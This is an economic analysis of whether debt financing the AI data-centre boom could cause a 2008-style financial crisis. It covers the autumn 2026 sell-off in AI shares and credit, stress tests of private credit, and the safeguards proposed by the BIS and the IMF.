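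Size is a weak defence, however, because subprime losses looked manageable too. The more important difference is how much the lenders have borrowed. If a lender has λ dollars of assets for every dollar of equity, and loses one dollar, it must shed another λ − 1 dollars of assets to get back to the same ratio, unless it raises new capital:

| Lender | Assets per dollar of equity | Further assets it sheds per dollar lost |
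|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, end of 2007 | $33.50 | $32.50 |
| Bank with 10% equity | $10 | $9 |
| BDC with equal debt and equity | $2 | $1 |
| Fund without debt | $1 | $0 |

A loss of $20 billion would make lenders like Bear Stearns shed $650 billion of other assets, but BDCs would shed only $20 billion. In practice lenders have some slack, so a small loss would make them shed at most these amounts. Still, as long as lightly indebted funds hold most of the risk, losses on AI loans would have to be far larger to cut off as much credit.

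Banks may be more exposed to AI debt than they appear. Before 2008, they set up vehicles that bought $1.3 trillion of assets with money from outside investors, and guaranteed most of the vehicles' debts. Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013) that the banks bore most of the losses. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion is similar, but any losses it covers would fall on a company with large profits and little debt. The funding lines banks provide to data centre vehicles are a closer match to the pre-2008 guarantees, and there is no public figure for their size.

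The vehicles of 2007 also financed themselves with debt that often fell due within weeks or days. When investors stopped renewing it, the banks had to pay. Most AI bonds and loans have years to run, and their holders can't demand early repayment just because they are frightened. The weak points are the credit lines that lending funds get from banks, and the funds that have promised small investors regular withdrawals.

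AI debt is backed by worse collateral than the mortgages of 2008 were. US house prices fell by about 27% between 2006 and 2012 but later passed their old peak, so a lender that seized a house in 2009 could rent it out and wait for prices to recover. Lenders that seize AI chips have to find a user before the chips become obsolete.

AI debt is about as opaque as mortgage debt was, though for different reasons. Mortgage bonds could contain thousands of loans, and some securities contained slices of other securities, so even experts couldn't work out who would lose what. AI deals involve far fewer borrowers. The hyperscalers publish accounts every quarter, but the terms of their private contracts with labs and developers are often secret. An investor could probably list most of the companies at risk if a large lab failed, but not work out how much each would lose.

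The losses would also fall on different households. Atif Mian, Kamalesh Rao and Amir Sufi estimated in *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (2013) that households cut spending by 5 to 7 cents for every dollar of lost housing wealth, and that poorer and more indebted households cut most. An estimate for shares is 3.2 cents. On these estimates, a crash in AI shares would have to destroy about 1.6 to 2.2 times as much wealth to reduce spending by the same amount.

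Banks have much more equity to absorb losses now than they did during the 2008 crisis. The common equity of the largest US banks rose from about 5.5% of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.7% at the end of 2023. The BIS called the gains in bank resilience over the past decade "encouraging, but not self-sustaining".

Governments have less room to respond than they did in 2008. US federal debt held by the public was about 35% of GDP in 2007 and is now around 100%. Across advanced economies, the BIS reported, budget deficits excluding interest and the effects of the business cycle have averaged 1.9% of GDP since 2022, compared with 1.1% in the two decades before. With inflation above target, central banks could also find it hard to repeat the rate cuts of 2007 and 2008, when the Federal Reserve lowered its rate from 5.25% to almost zero.

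### Officials and economists on both sides

In October 2025, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told a House of Lords committee that before the 2008 crisis people had wrongly dismissed subprime mortgages as too small to threaten the financial system. He was drawing a parallel with private credit after the collapse of Tricolor and the car parts maker First Brands, not with AI. But his argument also applies to AI, because the total value of the loans at risk is not enough to rule out a crisis.

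The limits that private credit funds put on withdrawals in 2026 only loosely resemble the fund freezes of 2007. BNP Paribas froze its funds because it could no longer value their mortgage bonds, whereas most private credit funds were applying a cap that their investors had accepted from the start. Private credit investors were also worried mainly about software companies, which would suffer if AI succeeded.

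Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued against the analogy in an interview with Reuters, also in October 2025. He thought the AI boom could end like the dotcom boom but was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis, because companies hadn't financed it with debt. Shareholders might lose heavily without much harm to banks.

Gourinchas's argument was stronger when he made it, because AI companies have borrowed heavily since then. His conclusion could still hold, because they have mostly borrowed for long terms from lenders with little debt. Bernanke's later research supports this reasoning. In *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018), he found that the panic in funding markets explained more of the recession's depth than the damage to households' finances did. AI debt is so far much less vulnerable to such a panic. The telecom bust, in which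 investors lost far more than banks did, therefore looks like a better guide than 2008 to an AI bust on its own.

But an AI bust might not come on its own. Andrea Maechler, the BIS's deputy general manager, told the news agency AFP that each of the BIS's four pressure points was "likely to be manageable", but that together they could amplify one another and threaten financial stability (eNCA, *BIS warns 'pressure points' putting global economy at risk*). Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point about cyber attacks. On a calm day an attack is a costly nuisance, but on 1 October 2008 or 16 March 2020 it could have made a crisis worse. If AI disappointed while hedge funds were already having to sell government bonds, lenders might react much more strongly to the same losses than they would in calm markets.

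The analogy with 2008 is most convincing when AI is one of several shocks, and much weaker as a claim that AI loans could do the damage that mortgages did.

### Could a correction move faster?

Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, warned about the speed of a correction rather than its size. He told the South China Morning Post that links within the financial system could make one "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes". *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) attributes a similar claim to the annual report, but the BIS's chapter on AI doesn't compare the speed of a correction with that of past crises. Lichtenberg repeats Zhang's remark and attributes the speed to hedge funds and private credit, but in the quotation Zhang blames the links between institutions and the way their weaknesses interact.

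Runs would probably be faster now than in 2008. The US bank Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion of deposits in about ten days in September 2008. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank used phones and computers to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. Share and bond prices can fall even faster.

A faster crisis isn't necessarily worse. More than a year passed between BNP Paribas freezing its funds and Lehman's failure, while the panic of 2020 went from record share prices to the Federal Reserve's announcement in about a month. Yet the 2020 panic did much less lasting damage to credit, partly because central banks acted within days. Speed is more dangerous when officials need time to find out who owes what, as they would with private AI deals.

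Private credit would probably be the slowest part of the system to unwind. A fund that buys back no more than 5% of its shares each quarter can return less than a fifth of its investors' money in a year. The companies that borrow from it might not notice a crash until their loans came due.

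## What credit markets did in the autumn 2026 sell-off

AI shares fell steeply between October and early December 2026, and lenders began to charge many AI companies more. The sell-off partly tested the BIS's June warning. The weakest AI borrowers found it much harder to raise money, while sound companies outside AI could still borrow on nearly the same terms.

### Default insurance before the autumn

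Graph 13.B is the basis for the BIS's remark that lenders were becoming warier. It compares the average price of credit default swaps (CDS) on 14 AI companies with an index of ordinary BBB-rated companies. The 14 include all five hyperscalers and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but not CoreWeave, because the BIS left out companies with junk ratings.

The average gives each company equal weight, so a large change in one can move it a long way. If Oracle's CDS price rose by 140 basis points and the other 13 didn't change, the average would rise by 10 basis points, halfway to the top of the BIS's chart. The graph therefore doesn't show whether investors are slightly worried about all 14 companies or very worried about one.

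Oracle's own CDS price was already high by the spring, and it set a record on each of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Oracle's CDS price (basis points) | Yearly chance of default it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 198 | 3.3% |
| 17 July | 198 | 3.3% |
| 14 October | 288 | 4.8% |
| 4 December | 385 | 6.4% |

The last column is based on the assumption that lenders recover 40% after a default. The first two prices come from 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, the third from KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* and the fourth from 信報's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*.

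In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk. Goldman Sachs's traders already saw signs of panic among lenders to AI companies that month, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026). But insuring Oracle's debt then cost little more than half what it would in December.

Riskier data-centre borrowers were finding it easier to borrow when the BIS issued its warning. In June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds to build a data centre for CoreWeave, at a rate of 7%, down from 10% seven months earlier (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By late September, buyers of highly rated bonds had become cautious about AI companies but were still bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters (2026, *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*).

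### The fall in AI shares

The first sharp fall centred on CoreWeave, which owed nearly $50 billion. Its shares lost about 15.5% on 14 October, and an index of chip makers fell for the sixth day in a row (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 25% over the five trading days to 16 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins*).

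Two weeks later the worry spread to much stronger companies. Alphabet's shares dropped 13% on 29 October, their worst day on record, after it reported slower growth in search advertising. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) attributes part of the slowdown to Google's own AI search mode. Intel's shares fell 29% the next day. The company expected weak sales of personal computers, partly because the AI boom had made memory chips expensive. The Nasdaq Composite ended its worst month in more than a year.

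The largest one-day fall came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and many of the winning candidates had promised to restrict data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, which wiped out more than $3 trillion of market value, according to Wallstreetcn's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that during the day Nvidia was down 9%, CoreWeave 12% and the chip maker AMD 15%.

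On 4 December the S&P 500 fell another 1.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 2.4%, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest in more than three years. Nvidia fell 7.8%, but it was also likely to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). Most shares outside technology rose that day, according to AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

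### Hyperscalers

Reuters compared 110 AI-related bonds that fall due between 2029 and 2033. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) reports how much their spreads had risen over the three months to early December:

| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chip makers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
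| Oracle | 178 |

If CDS prices moved by the same amounts as these spreads, and the three Chinese companies' prices didn't move, the average in Graph 13.B would have risen by about 30 basis points in three months. That is more than the range covered by the upper half of the BIS's chart. Oracle would account for over two fifths of the rise.

An extra 15 basis points makes almost no difference to a company like Microsoft. On a $25 billion bond, it adds $37.5 million a year to its interest bill. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over in the third quarter after paying for its data centres.

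Companies also have to pay a little more on new bonds than on their existing ones to attract enough buyers. AI companies paid about 18 basis points extra in early November, compared with an average of about 8 since the start of 2025. Other companies paid less than 7. These figures come from Wallstreetcn's summary of a report by Amanda Lynam, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs.

The five hyperscalers kept borrowing despite higher costs. They sold $67 billion of bonds in the week before the election results, including Microsoft's first dollar bond since 2017. That brought their total for the year to $296 billion, more than Goldman had forecast for all of 2026. Goldman expects them to sell another $440 billion in 2027. Data-centre projects would add about $300 billion, and neither figure includes borrowing by neoclouds, chip makers or power companies.

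Goldman thought some hyperscalers were borrowing early because they feared lenders might become less willing to lend later. Meta told regulators that it wanted to secure capital before its competitors used up the available funding. Rising bond sales may therefore partly reflect fear of a pullback in financing.

In late October S&P lowered its outlook for Meta's and Broadcom's ratings, partly because of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets. Goldman argued that most large AI companies are rated so highly that they could probably still sell bonds after several downgrades.

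### Oracle

Oracle is much closer to junk. On 4 December one of its bonds due in 2036 yielded 8.91%, about 3.9 percentage points more than a ten-year US government bond. In July the spread on its 2036 debt had been about 2 points. In late November, *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) concluded from rising CDS prices that investors were pricing both companies' debt like junk.

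A CDS price of 385 basis points would cover the losses if Oracle had about a 28% chance of defaulting within five years. Investors probably think the true chance is lower, because CDS sellers want a profit for taking the risk. Oracle also raised $20 billion in November, so lenders were still willing to lend to it.

Oracle could affect other borrowers without defaulting. In July it had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade corporate debt, more than any other company outside finance. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, or must sell most of the bonds that lose that grade. If Oracle were downgraded to junk, these funds would have to find buyers in a US junk bond market worth only about $1.5 trillion. Investors who bought Oracle's bonds would have less money for other junk borrowers, including some with no connection to AI.

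Another S&P downgrade alone wouldn't cause this, because the index uses the middle of three agencies' ratings. In July Moody's rated Oracle two steps above junk, with a negative outlook. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote that month that a fall to junk was not imminent but would depend in the longer run on whether Oracle could turn its investment into revenue.

### Neoclouds and data-centre developers

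CoreWeave's bonds fell furthest. By mid-October its debt due in 2032 was selling for 77 cents on the dollar and yielding more than 15%. Insuring $10 million of its debt cost more than $1 million a year, or over 1,000 basis points. At that price, sellers of the insurance would break even if CoreWeave had about a 60% chance of defaulting within five years.

The yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bonds passed 16% in early November, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). CoreWeave still pays the 9.625% interest it promised when it sold them, but the higher yield will matter when it needs to borrow again. Borrowing $1 billion costs about $96 million a year at 9.625% and $160 million at 16%. A neocloud that has agreed to supply computing power at a fixed price can't easily pass that increase on to its customers.

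CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that investors sometimes misunderstand a new kind of technology company and act irrationally. Even if he is right about CoreWeave's prospects, a company that depends on new loans can fail if lenders misjudge it and stop lending.

Borrowing became harder for other developers too. In November, banks and loan investors demanded stricter terms from AI infrastructure borrowers, and some neoclouds shelved bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Terms tightened even when a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment. Some lenders may have doubted that developers could finish their projects on time. Others may have had enough exposure to the same few hyperscalers. For example, a guarantee from Meta is worth less to an insurer that already owns as many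 Meta bonds as its rules allow.

Goldman expects private investment funds to finance developers that can't borrow in public markets. These funds have $4.6 trillion left to invest across all kinds of private investment, and only part of it can go into loans. If developers turn to private lenders, bond prices will give a less complete picture of the risk, because private loans are rarely traded.

Coverage of the sell-off up to 4 December describes falling bond prices, more expensive insurance and postponed deals, but no default by an AI infrastructure borrower. A small private developer could have missed a payment without the news becoming public, but a default by CoreWeave or another large bond issuer would very likely have been reported.

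### Companies outside AI

Investment-grade spreads rose by only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10% from its peak, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). A company refinancing $100 million would pay an extra $110,000 a year in interest. Spreads were still lower than they had been for about three quarters of the time since the 2008 crisis.

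The junk bond market as a whole was also fairly calm, at least until the election. The average spread was about 3.2 percentage points on 4 November, according to Goldman, far below its peaks in 2008 and 2020.

The average yield on junk bonds reached an 18-month high of 8.41% in mid-October, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) reported. But the average spread was lower than in March 2026, so rising government bond yields explain that high better than fear of default does.

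The weakest companies were in difficulty. Spreads on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk class, passed 1,200 basis points in November. The gap between CCC spreads and those of the wider junk market was the largest on record. With government bonds yielding about 5%, a CCC-rated company that refinanced $100 million would pay about $17 million a year in interest, if it could find a lender.

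It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. Some CCC-rated companies may be AI suppliers, and others may be software firms that are losing customers to AI. High interest rates and energy prices also hurt heavily indebted companies in every industry. Separating these causes would require data on CCC spreads by industry.

The BIS had expected trouble to spread mainly through share prices, so the small rise in investment-grade spreads is evidence against a strong link between share prices and credit. But the fall in shares was narrow. If technology companies made up 40% of the S&P 500 and lost a quarter of their value while other shares stayed the same, the index would fall by 10%. The furniture maker's net worth would be unchanged, so in Merton's model its spread would not rise. The autumn sell-off is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if share prices fell 10% across every industry.

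Investors also moved money into safer bonds. On 4 December the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, so a sound company whose spread hadn't changed could borrow slightly more cheaply. Weak jobs data also contributed to the fall.

### Why investors sold

Doubts about returns were probably the most persistent cause. Investors sold technology shares at the end of October because they questioned whether AI would repay its enormous cost, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target.

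OpenAI's annualised revenue was still nearly four times what it had earned in 2025. The disappointment was much milder than the 50% fall in productivity that the BIS assumed, but it alarmed Oracle's lenders because OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI currently earns from all its customers. 信報 saw little danger to Oracle's sales over the next 12 months but more doubt about its sales target of $225 billion for the 2030 financial year.

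The volume of new bonds can push up spreads even if nobody expects more defaults. Suppose a pension fund is willing to hold $100 million of Alphabet's debt and already has that much. It will buy more only if the new bonds pay enough to make up for the risk of holding more of one company's debt. This would explain why buyers were becoming choosy in September, before share prices fell most steeply, and why even highly rated AI companies had to pay more on new bonds than other companies did.

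Fear of default seems to explain Oracle's trouble better than a glut of bonds does. In March 2020, the rush for cash made corporate bonds much cheaper than default insurance implied. In December 2026, however, the spread on Oracle's 2036 bonds was 389 basis points, close to the 385 on its default insurance. This isn't conclusive, because banks that lend to Oracle often buy insurance on it, so heavy borrowing can widen both spreads.

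Fear of limits on data centres became important after the election. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall on 5 November to voters' rejection of data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity developers were expected to add in the United States in 2028. Goldman's economists thought that state and local bans might affect about 45% of planned capacity but would be short-lived, and that a change in federal rules was unlikely.

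Such limits would create different winners and losers among AI companies than a fall in demand would. A developer with $1 billion of debt at 7% would owe $70 million in interest for each year that a ban delayed its first rent. Chip makers and contractors would lose orders. But owners of finished data centres could charge more because they would have fewer competitors, and a hyperscaler that couldn't build would have more cash to repay its debts. A ban could cause an investment bust even if AI were earning as much as investors had hoped.

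The election can't explain most of CoreWeave's losses, because its bonds were already yielding more than 15% three weeks earlier. Interest rates may have contributed to that first fall. On 14 October US inflation came in higher than expected, and the ten-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5.3%. Phillips and Peck thought this might have added to the selling but found no clear single cause. By early December traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate that month. The two triggers the BIS had named were therefore present together, so it is hard to say how much damage either would have done alone.

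### Links the sell-off could not test

The largest untested link is the fall in capex. None of the autumn reports describes a hyperscaler cutting its spending plans. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had spent most of their 2026 budgets before the worst of the sell-off. Their plans for 2027 will be a better test. Companies usually give such figures with their results in late January or early February.

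The hyperscalers kept spending during the sell-off, so their suppliers still had orders. A contractor's bonds may fall in price when investors expect fewer orders, but the contractor can still pay its workers and lenders while the orders keep coming. The sell-off therefore provides almost no evidence on how many suppliers would default in an investment bust.

The sell-off showed that the steps needn't happen in the order the BIS gave. Lenders became warier of neoclouds before capex had fallen, because they could see the danger coming. Their caution can bring a bust closer if developers have to stop building for lack of money. It can also make a bust less harmful, since a neocloud that shelves a bond sale in November has less debt to default on later.

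Losses on private loans would take longer to appear. BDCs value their loans at the end of each quarter and typically publish the results one or two months later, so most of their figures for the fourth quarter of 2026 will come out in February and March 2027.

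## Stress tests and proposed safeguards

The autumn sell-off did not test the later steps of the BIS's chain, but several authorities and researchers have simulated parts of that chain. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled an AI bust directly. The main tests of private credit use other shocks, such as a repeat of 2008 or a breakdown in world trade.

### The IMF's AI bust

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, includes scenarios for how the economy could depart from the forecast. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes three for AI. In the best, AI raises productivity and growth is strong without much inflation. In another, AI works but chip makers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while. In the worst, AI or the profits from it fall far short of expectations. US investment and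 Asian exports drop, shares crash, the dollar weakens, and world growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF did not say which scenario was most likely.

The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4% in 2027. If growth in 2028 would otherwise be similar, the bust would reduce it to about 2.1%. That would be a bad year, but not as bad as 2009, when the world economy shrank.

The 1.3-point estimate measures lost output, not loan losses. Falling investment and exports would reduce growth even if every AI company repaid its debts, so the estimate doesn't show whether a furniture maker could still borrow.

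Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) report in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that banks with 22% of the world's bank assets would fall below regulatory capital limits in the adverse scenario of the IMF's separate bank stress test, up from 18% a year earlier. They don't describe that scenario as an AI bust, so the 22% is not an estimate of a bust's effects, but it does suggest that many banks would enter one with little capital to spare.

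Vamvakidis and Wu also count 14 circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. More than two thirds of the funding was debt, which has to be repaid, so these deals could lead to defaults more easily than deals made up only of share purchases.

The IMF was calmer in its April 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*, which judged the risks to financial stability from hyperscalers' debt "contained". It found that hyperscalers and chip developers were financially strong, while power suppliers and data-centre operators were more sensitive to the cost of rapid expansion. The IMF had then counted a little over $100 billion of hyperscaler bonds since January 2025. By November, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 alone, about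 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The IMF's judgement may still be right, but it was based on much less debt.

In its April report, the IMF also stress-tested companies that borrow from direct lending funds. The IMF counted a company as distressed if it still had a cash shortfall after using up its reserves. If interest rates rose sharply or earnings fell steeply, the share of distressed borrowers could more than double from its level in a baseline built on the US rate increases of 2022–25. The test doesn't follow the losses to the funds' own lenders.

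### A repeat of 2008 at private credit funds

In *Stress Testing Private Credit*, Chernenko and Scharfstein (2025) simulated what would happen to BDCs if their borrowers defaulted as often as similarly risky companies did in the 2008 crisis. Their July 2026 draft covers 104 BDCs that together hold 91% of the sector's assets. They followed each one for ten quarters and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

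The results depend mostly on the ratio of a BDC's assets to its debt. The law limits debt to twice equity, so the ratio must be at least 150%, and banks often set similar or stricter limits. Suppose a BDC has assets of 200 and debt of 100, and losses reduce its assets to 145, which is 5 less than it needs. To get back to 150%, it has to sell loans worth 10, twice the shortfall, and use the money to repay debt, which leaves it with assets of 135 and debt of 90.

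In the simulation, the median BDC's ratio fell from 199% to 153%, and 56 of the 104 hit their limit at some point. Within two years the median BDC had cut its debt by an amount equal to 13.7% of its initial assets. About 60% of the total reduction came from selling assets. The rest came from cash reserves and from loan repayments that the BDCs would normally have lent out again.

If all BDCs shrank by 14%, they would shed about $80 billion, or roughly 3% of private credit worldwide. Borrowers wouldn't lose all of this credit, because a borrower keeps its money when a BDC sells the loan to another investor. However, the buyer then has less to lend to others.

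Chernenko and Scharfstein also considered a scenario in which BDCs can't sell their loans. In this scenario, about half of the BDCs that are listed or offer regular withdrawals broke the terms of their bank credit lines, but nearly all recovered when the banks gave them time, and the banks lost nothing. During the 2008 crisis, banks were similarly patient with Allied Capital and American Capital, two BDCs with very risky portfolios, and did not lose money on them.

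These results are much more reassuring about banks than the BIS's warning was. However, the simulation leaves out how forced sales by one fund lower the value of similar loans held by others. It also bases each industry's default rate on past downturns, none of which involved a collapse in demand for AI computing. Banks might be less patient if they were losing money on data centres at the same time.

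### The Bank of England's test of private markets

The Bank of England is testing how banks and funds would react to one another in a crisis, which is closer to the BIS's concern. More than 40 firms are taking part, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). There are no results yet, and the Bank plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

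In the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), geopolitical conflict breaks up trade and makes energy and computer hardware scarce. US shares fall by about 35% in the first year. UK inflation and the Bank's interest rate both peak at 7%, and the UK economy shrinks by 4%. By the second year, British companies with junk ratings pay about 18% to borrow. In November 2026 only the weakest US companies, those rated CCC, faced costs that high. The industry group AIMA supports the exercise but calls the scenario "deliberately very severe" in *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026).

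The Bank built several of the BIS's concerns into the scenario. In it, investors ask to withdraw more money from some funds than the funds' caps allow, lenders discover that borrowers have pledged the same assets twice, and a large life insurer suffers heavy losses on private investments. Technology companies lose 20% of their revenue and half their share value.

But the exercise's scenario starts with a shortage of hardware, not with disappointing returns on AI. A shortage could support the resale value of chips that neoclouds already own, whereas an AI bust would probably create a surplus. The exercise may therefore understate losses on loans secured on chips. The Bank may fill this gap, as it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

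### Official warnings and opinion surveys

Central banks share the BIS's worry about hidden links between AI companies and their lenders but sound calmer about banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress more likely to spread. It also found that market swings since July had spread little to other markets and that the UK financial system had been resilient.

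The European Central Bank raised similar concerns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), warning that AI share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much demand is real. It also found that high capital ratios were supporting euro area banks. These findings are expert judgements rather than calculated losses.

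The US evidence is weaker still. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of respondents saw AI as a significant risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The Fed usually surveys only about two dozen market participants and academics, so the increase could reflect just nine more people naming AI. Some respondents may have been thinking of cyber attacks or lost jobs rather than bad loans.

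### What the BIS's proposals would protect

The BIS's financial proposals mainly address the later stages of contagion, when lenders take losses and stop lending to other borrowers. They would do little to stop hyperscalers from over-investing or to help a contractor that loses its customers.

The BIS wants countries to finish applying Basel III, the international bank rules agreed after the 2008 crisis. A bank with more capital can lose money on a data centre without cutting its lending to unrelated businesses, but holding more capital makes loans slightly more expensive. If a bank has to fund $1 more of every $100 loan with equity instead of debt, and its shareholders expect a return of 10% while its lenders accept 5%, the loan costs the bank an extra 5 cents a year, or 5 basis points.

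A more serious objection is that strict bank rules push lending into private credit. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein argued in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2026) that capital rules make lending to private credit funds more attractive to banks than lending directly to mid-sized companies. The BIS would address this by applying comparable standards to similar risks, whether or not the lender is a bank.

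Progress on bank capital has been mixed. The UK's Financial Policy Committee kept an extra capital requirement for banks at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). But in December 2025 it had lowered its benchmark for banks' overall capital requirements from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. In November 2026 the Bank of England said its completed capital review would support growth. In November 2025 US regulators also eased a limit on borrowing by the largest banks. The BIS had warned against giving up bank resilience "in pursuit of short-term competitive considerations".

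The IMF would go further than the BIS. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend special capital requirements and concentration limits for banks' exposures to AI and private credit. A concentration limit could be useful if regulators added up all the loans that depend on one AI lab's payments, even when the borrowers are different companies.

Minimum haircuts would reduce forced sales of bonds and shares. A haircut is the margin by which collateral must exceed a loan. If the haircut is 2%, a hedge fund can borrow $98 against $100 of bonds, so each $1 of its own money supports $50 of bonds. The table shows what happens when nervous lenders raise the haircut to 10% for a fund that has already borrowed as much as it can.

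| Haircut before the shock | Bonds held per $1 of the fund's own money | Share of bonds it must sell |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | 90% |
| 2% | $50 | 80% |
| 5% | $20 | 50% |

The BIS proposed minimum haircuts for loans against securities. A higher minimum in good times leads to smaller sales in a downturn. But hedge funds also use these loans to buy government bonds, and if they bought fewer, governments might have to pay more to borrow. The minimums wouldn't apply to a neocloud's loan against its chips, because chips aren't securities.

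Tighter liquidity rules for open-ended funds would make frightened investors less likely to force a fund to sell assets or stop lending. In Chernenko and Scharfstein's simulation, BDCs that offer regular withdrawals had to cut their debt by 9 to 13 percentage points more than other BDCs with similar debt and risk. But US law classes these BDCs as closed-end funds, so a rule written only for open-ended funds could miss them.

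Such rules also reduce lending in normal times. A fund that keeps 10% of its assets in cash instead of 4% can lend 90% of its assets instead of 96%. The fund industry has resisted related changes before. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed making investors who leave a mutual fund bear the trading costs they cause, but it left this out of the rules it adopted in 2024.

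Central clearing would do the least for AI lending itself. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays one side if the other defaults. This could keep trouble at a hedge fund from spreading through the government bond market during an AI bust. But a clearing house requires more collateral when prices swing, which can drain its members' cash when they most need it. The SEC has ordered central clearing for most trades in US government bonds. In 2025 it postponed the deadlines by a year, to the end of 2026 for purchases and mid-2027 for loans against the bonds.

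Better reporting would help regulators see who could lose money and how much. *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?*, published by the Boston Fed, points out that most US private credit remains opaque to them. Fund managers often object that detailed reports are expensive and could reveal confidential information about borrowers. Reporting confidentially to regulators would avoid much of the confidentiality problem, but even this has met resistance, and US regulators postponed an expanded version of these reports three times in 2025.

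The BIS asked for detailed data on private credit, funds' debts and their ties to banks. It did not list the leases and guarantees between hyperscalers and data-centre developers, which determine who pays if a data centre stands empty.

### Limits on a rescue

If these safeguards failed, governments and central banks would have less room to help than in 2008 or 2020. The IMF doesn't expect core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% in the United States and the euro area until mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). In the IMF's AI bust scenario, growth is weaker in 2028. A central bank that cut interest rates sharply before mid-2028 would risk more inflation.

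The bust would probably ease the conflict, since data centres would buy less electricity and fewer memory chips. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, also argues that AI can expand what the economy can produce without necessarily raising inflation, 凤凰网 reported. That would give central banks more freedom to cut rates, but they could hardly rely on it if AI had just fallen short of expectations.

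High public debt limits governments in a different way. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, pays 5% interest and otherwise balances its budget. If GDP, including inflation, grows by 4% a year, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by about 1 percentage point a year. If a bust cuts growth to 1%, the ratio rises by about 4 points. A relief package the size of the $2 trillion one the US Congress passed in 2020 would add further debt equal to about 6% of today's US GDP.

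A government can still borrow that much if investors trust it. In many past crises, investors rushed to buy government bonds, which made borrowing cheaper when governments needed it. The IMF's April report shows that this has become less dependable. Between 2009 and 2020, US government bonds gained value every time shares fell substantially, but since then the two have often fallen together.

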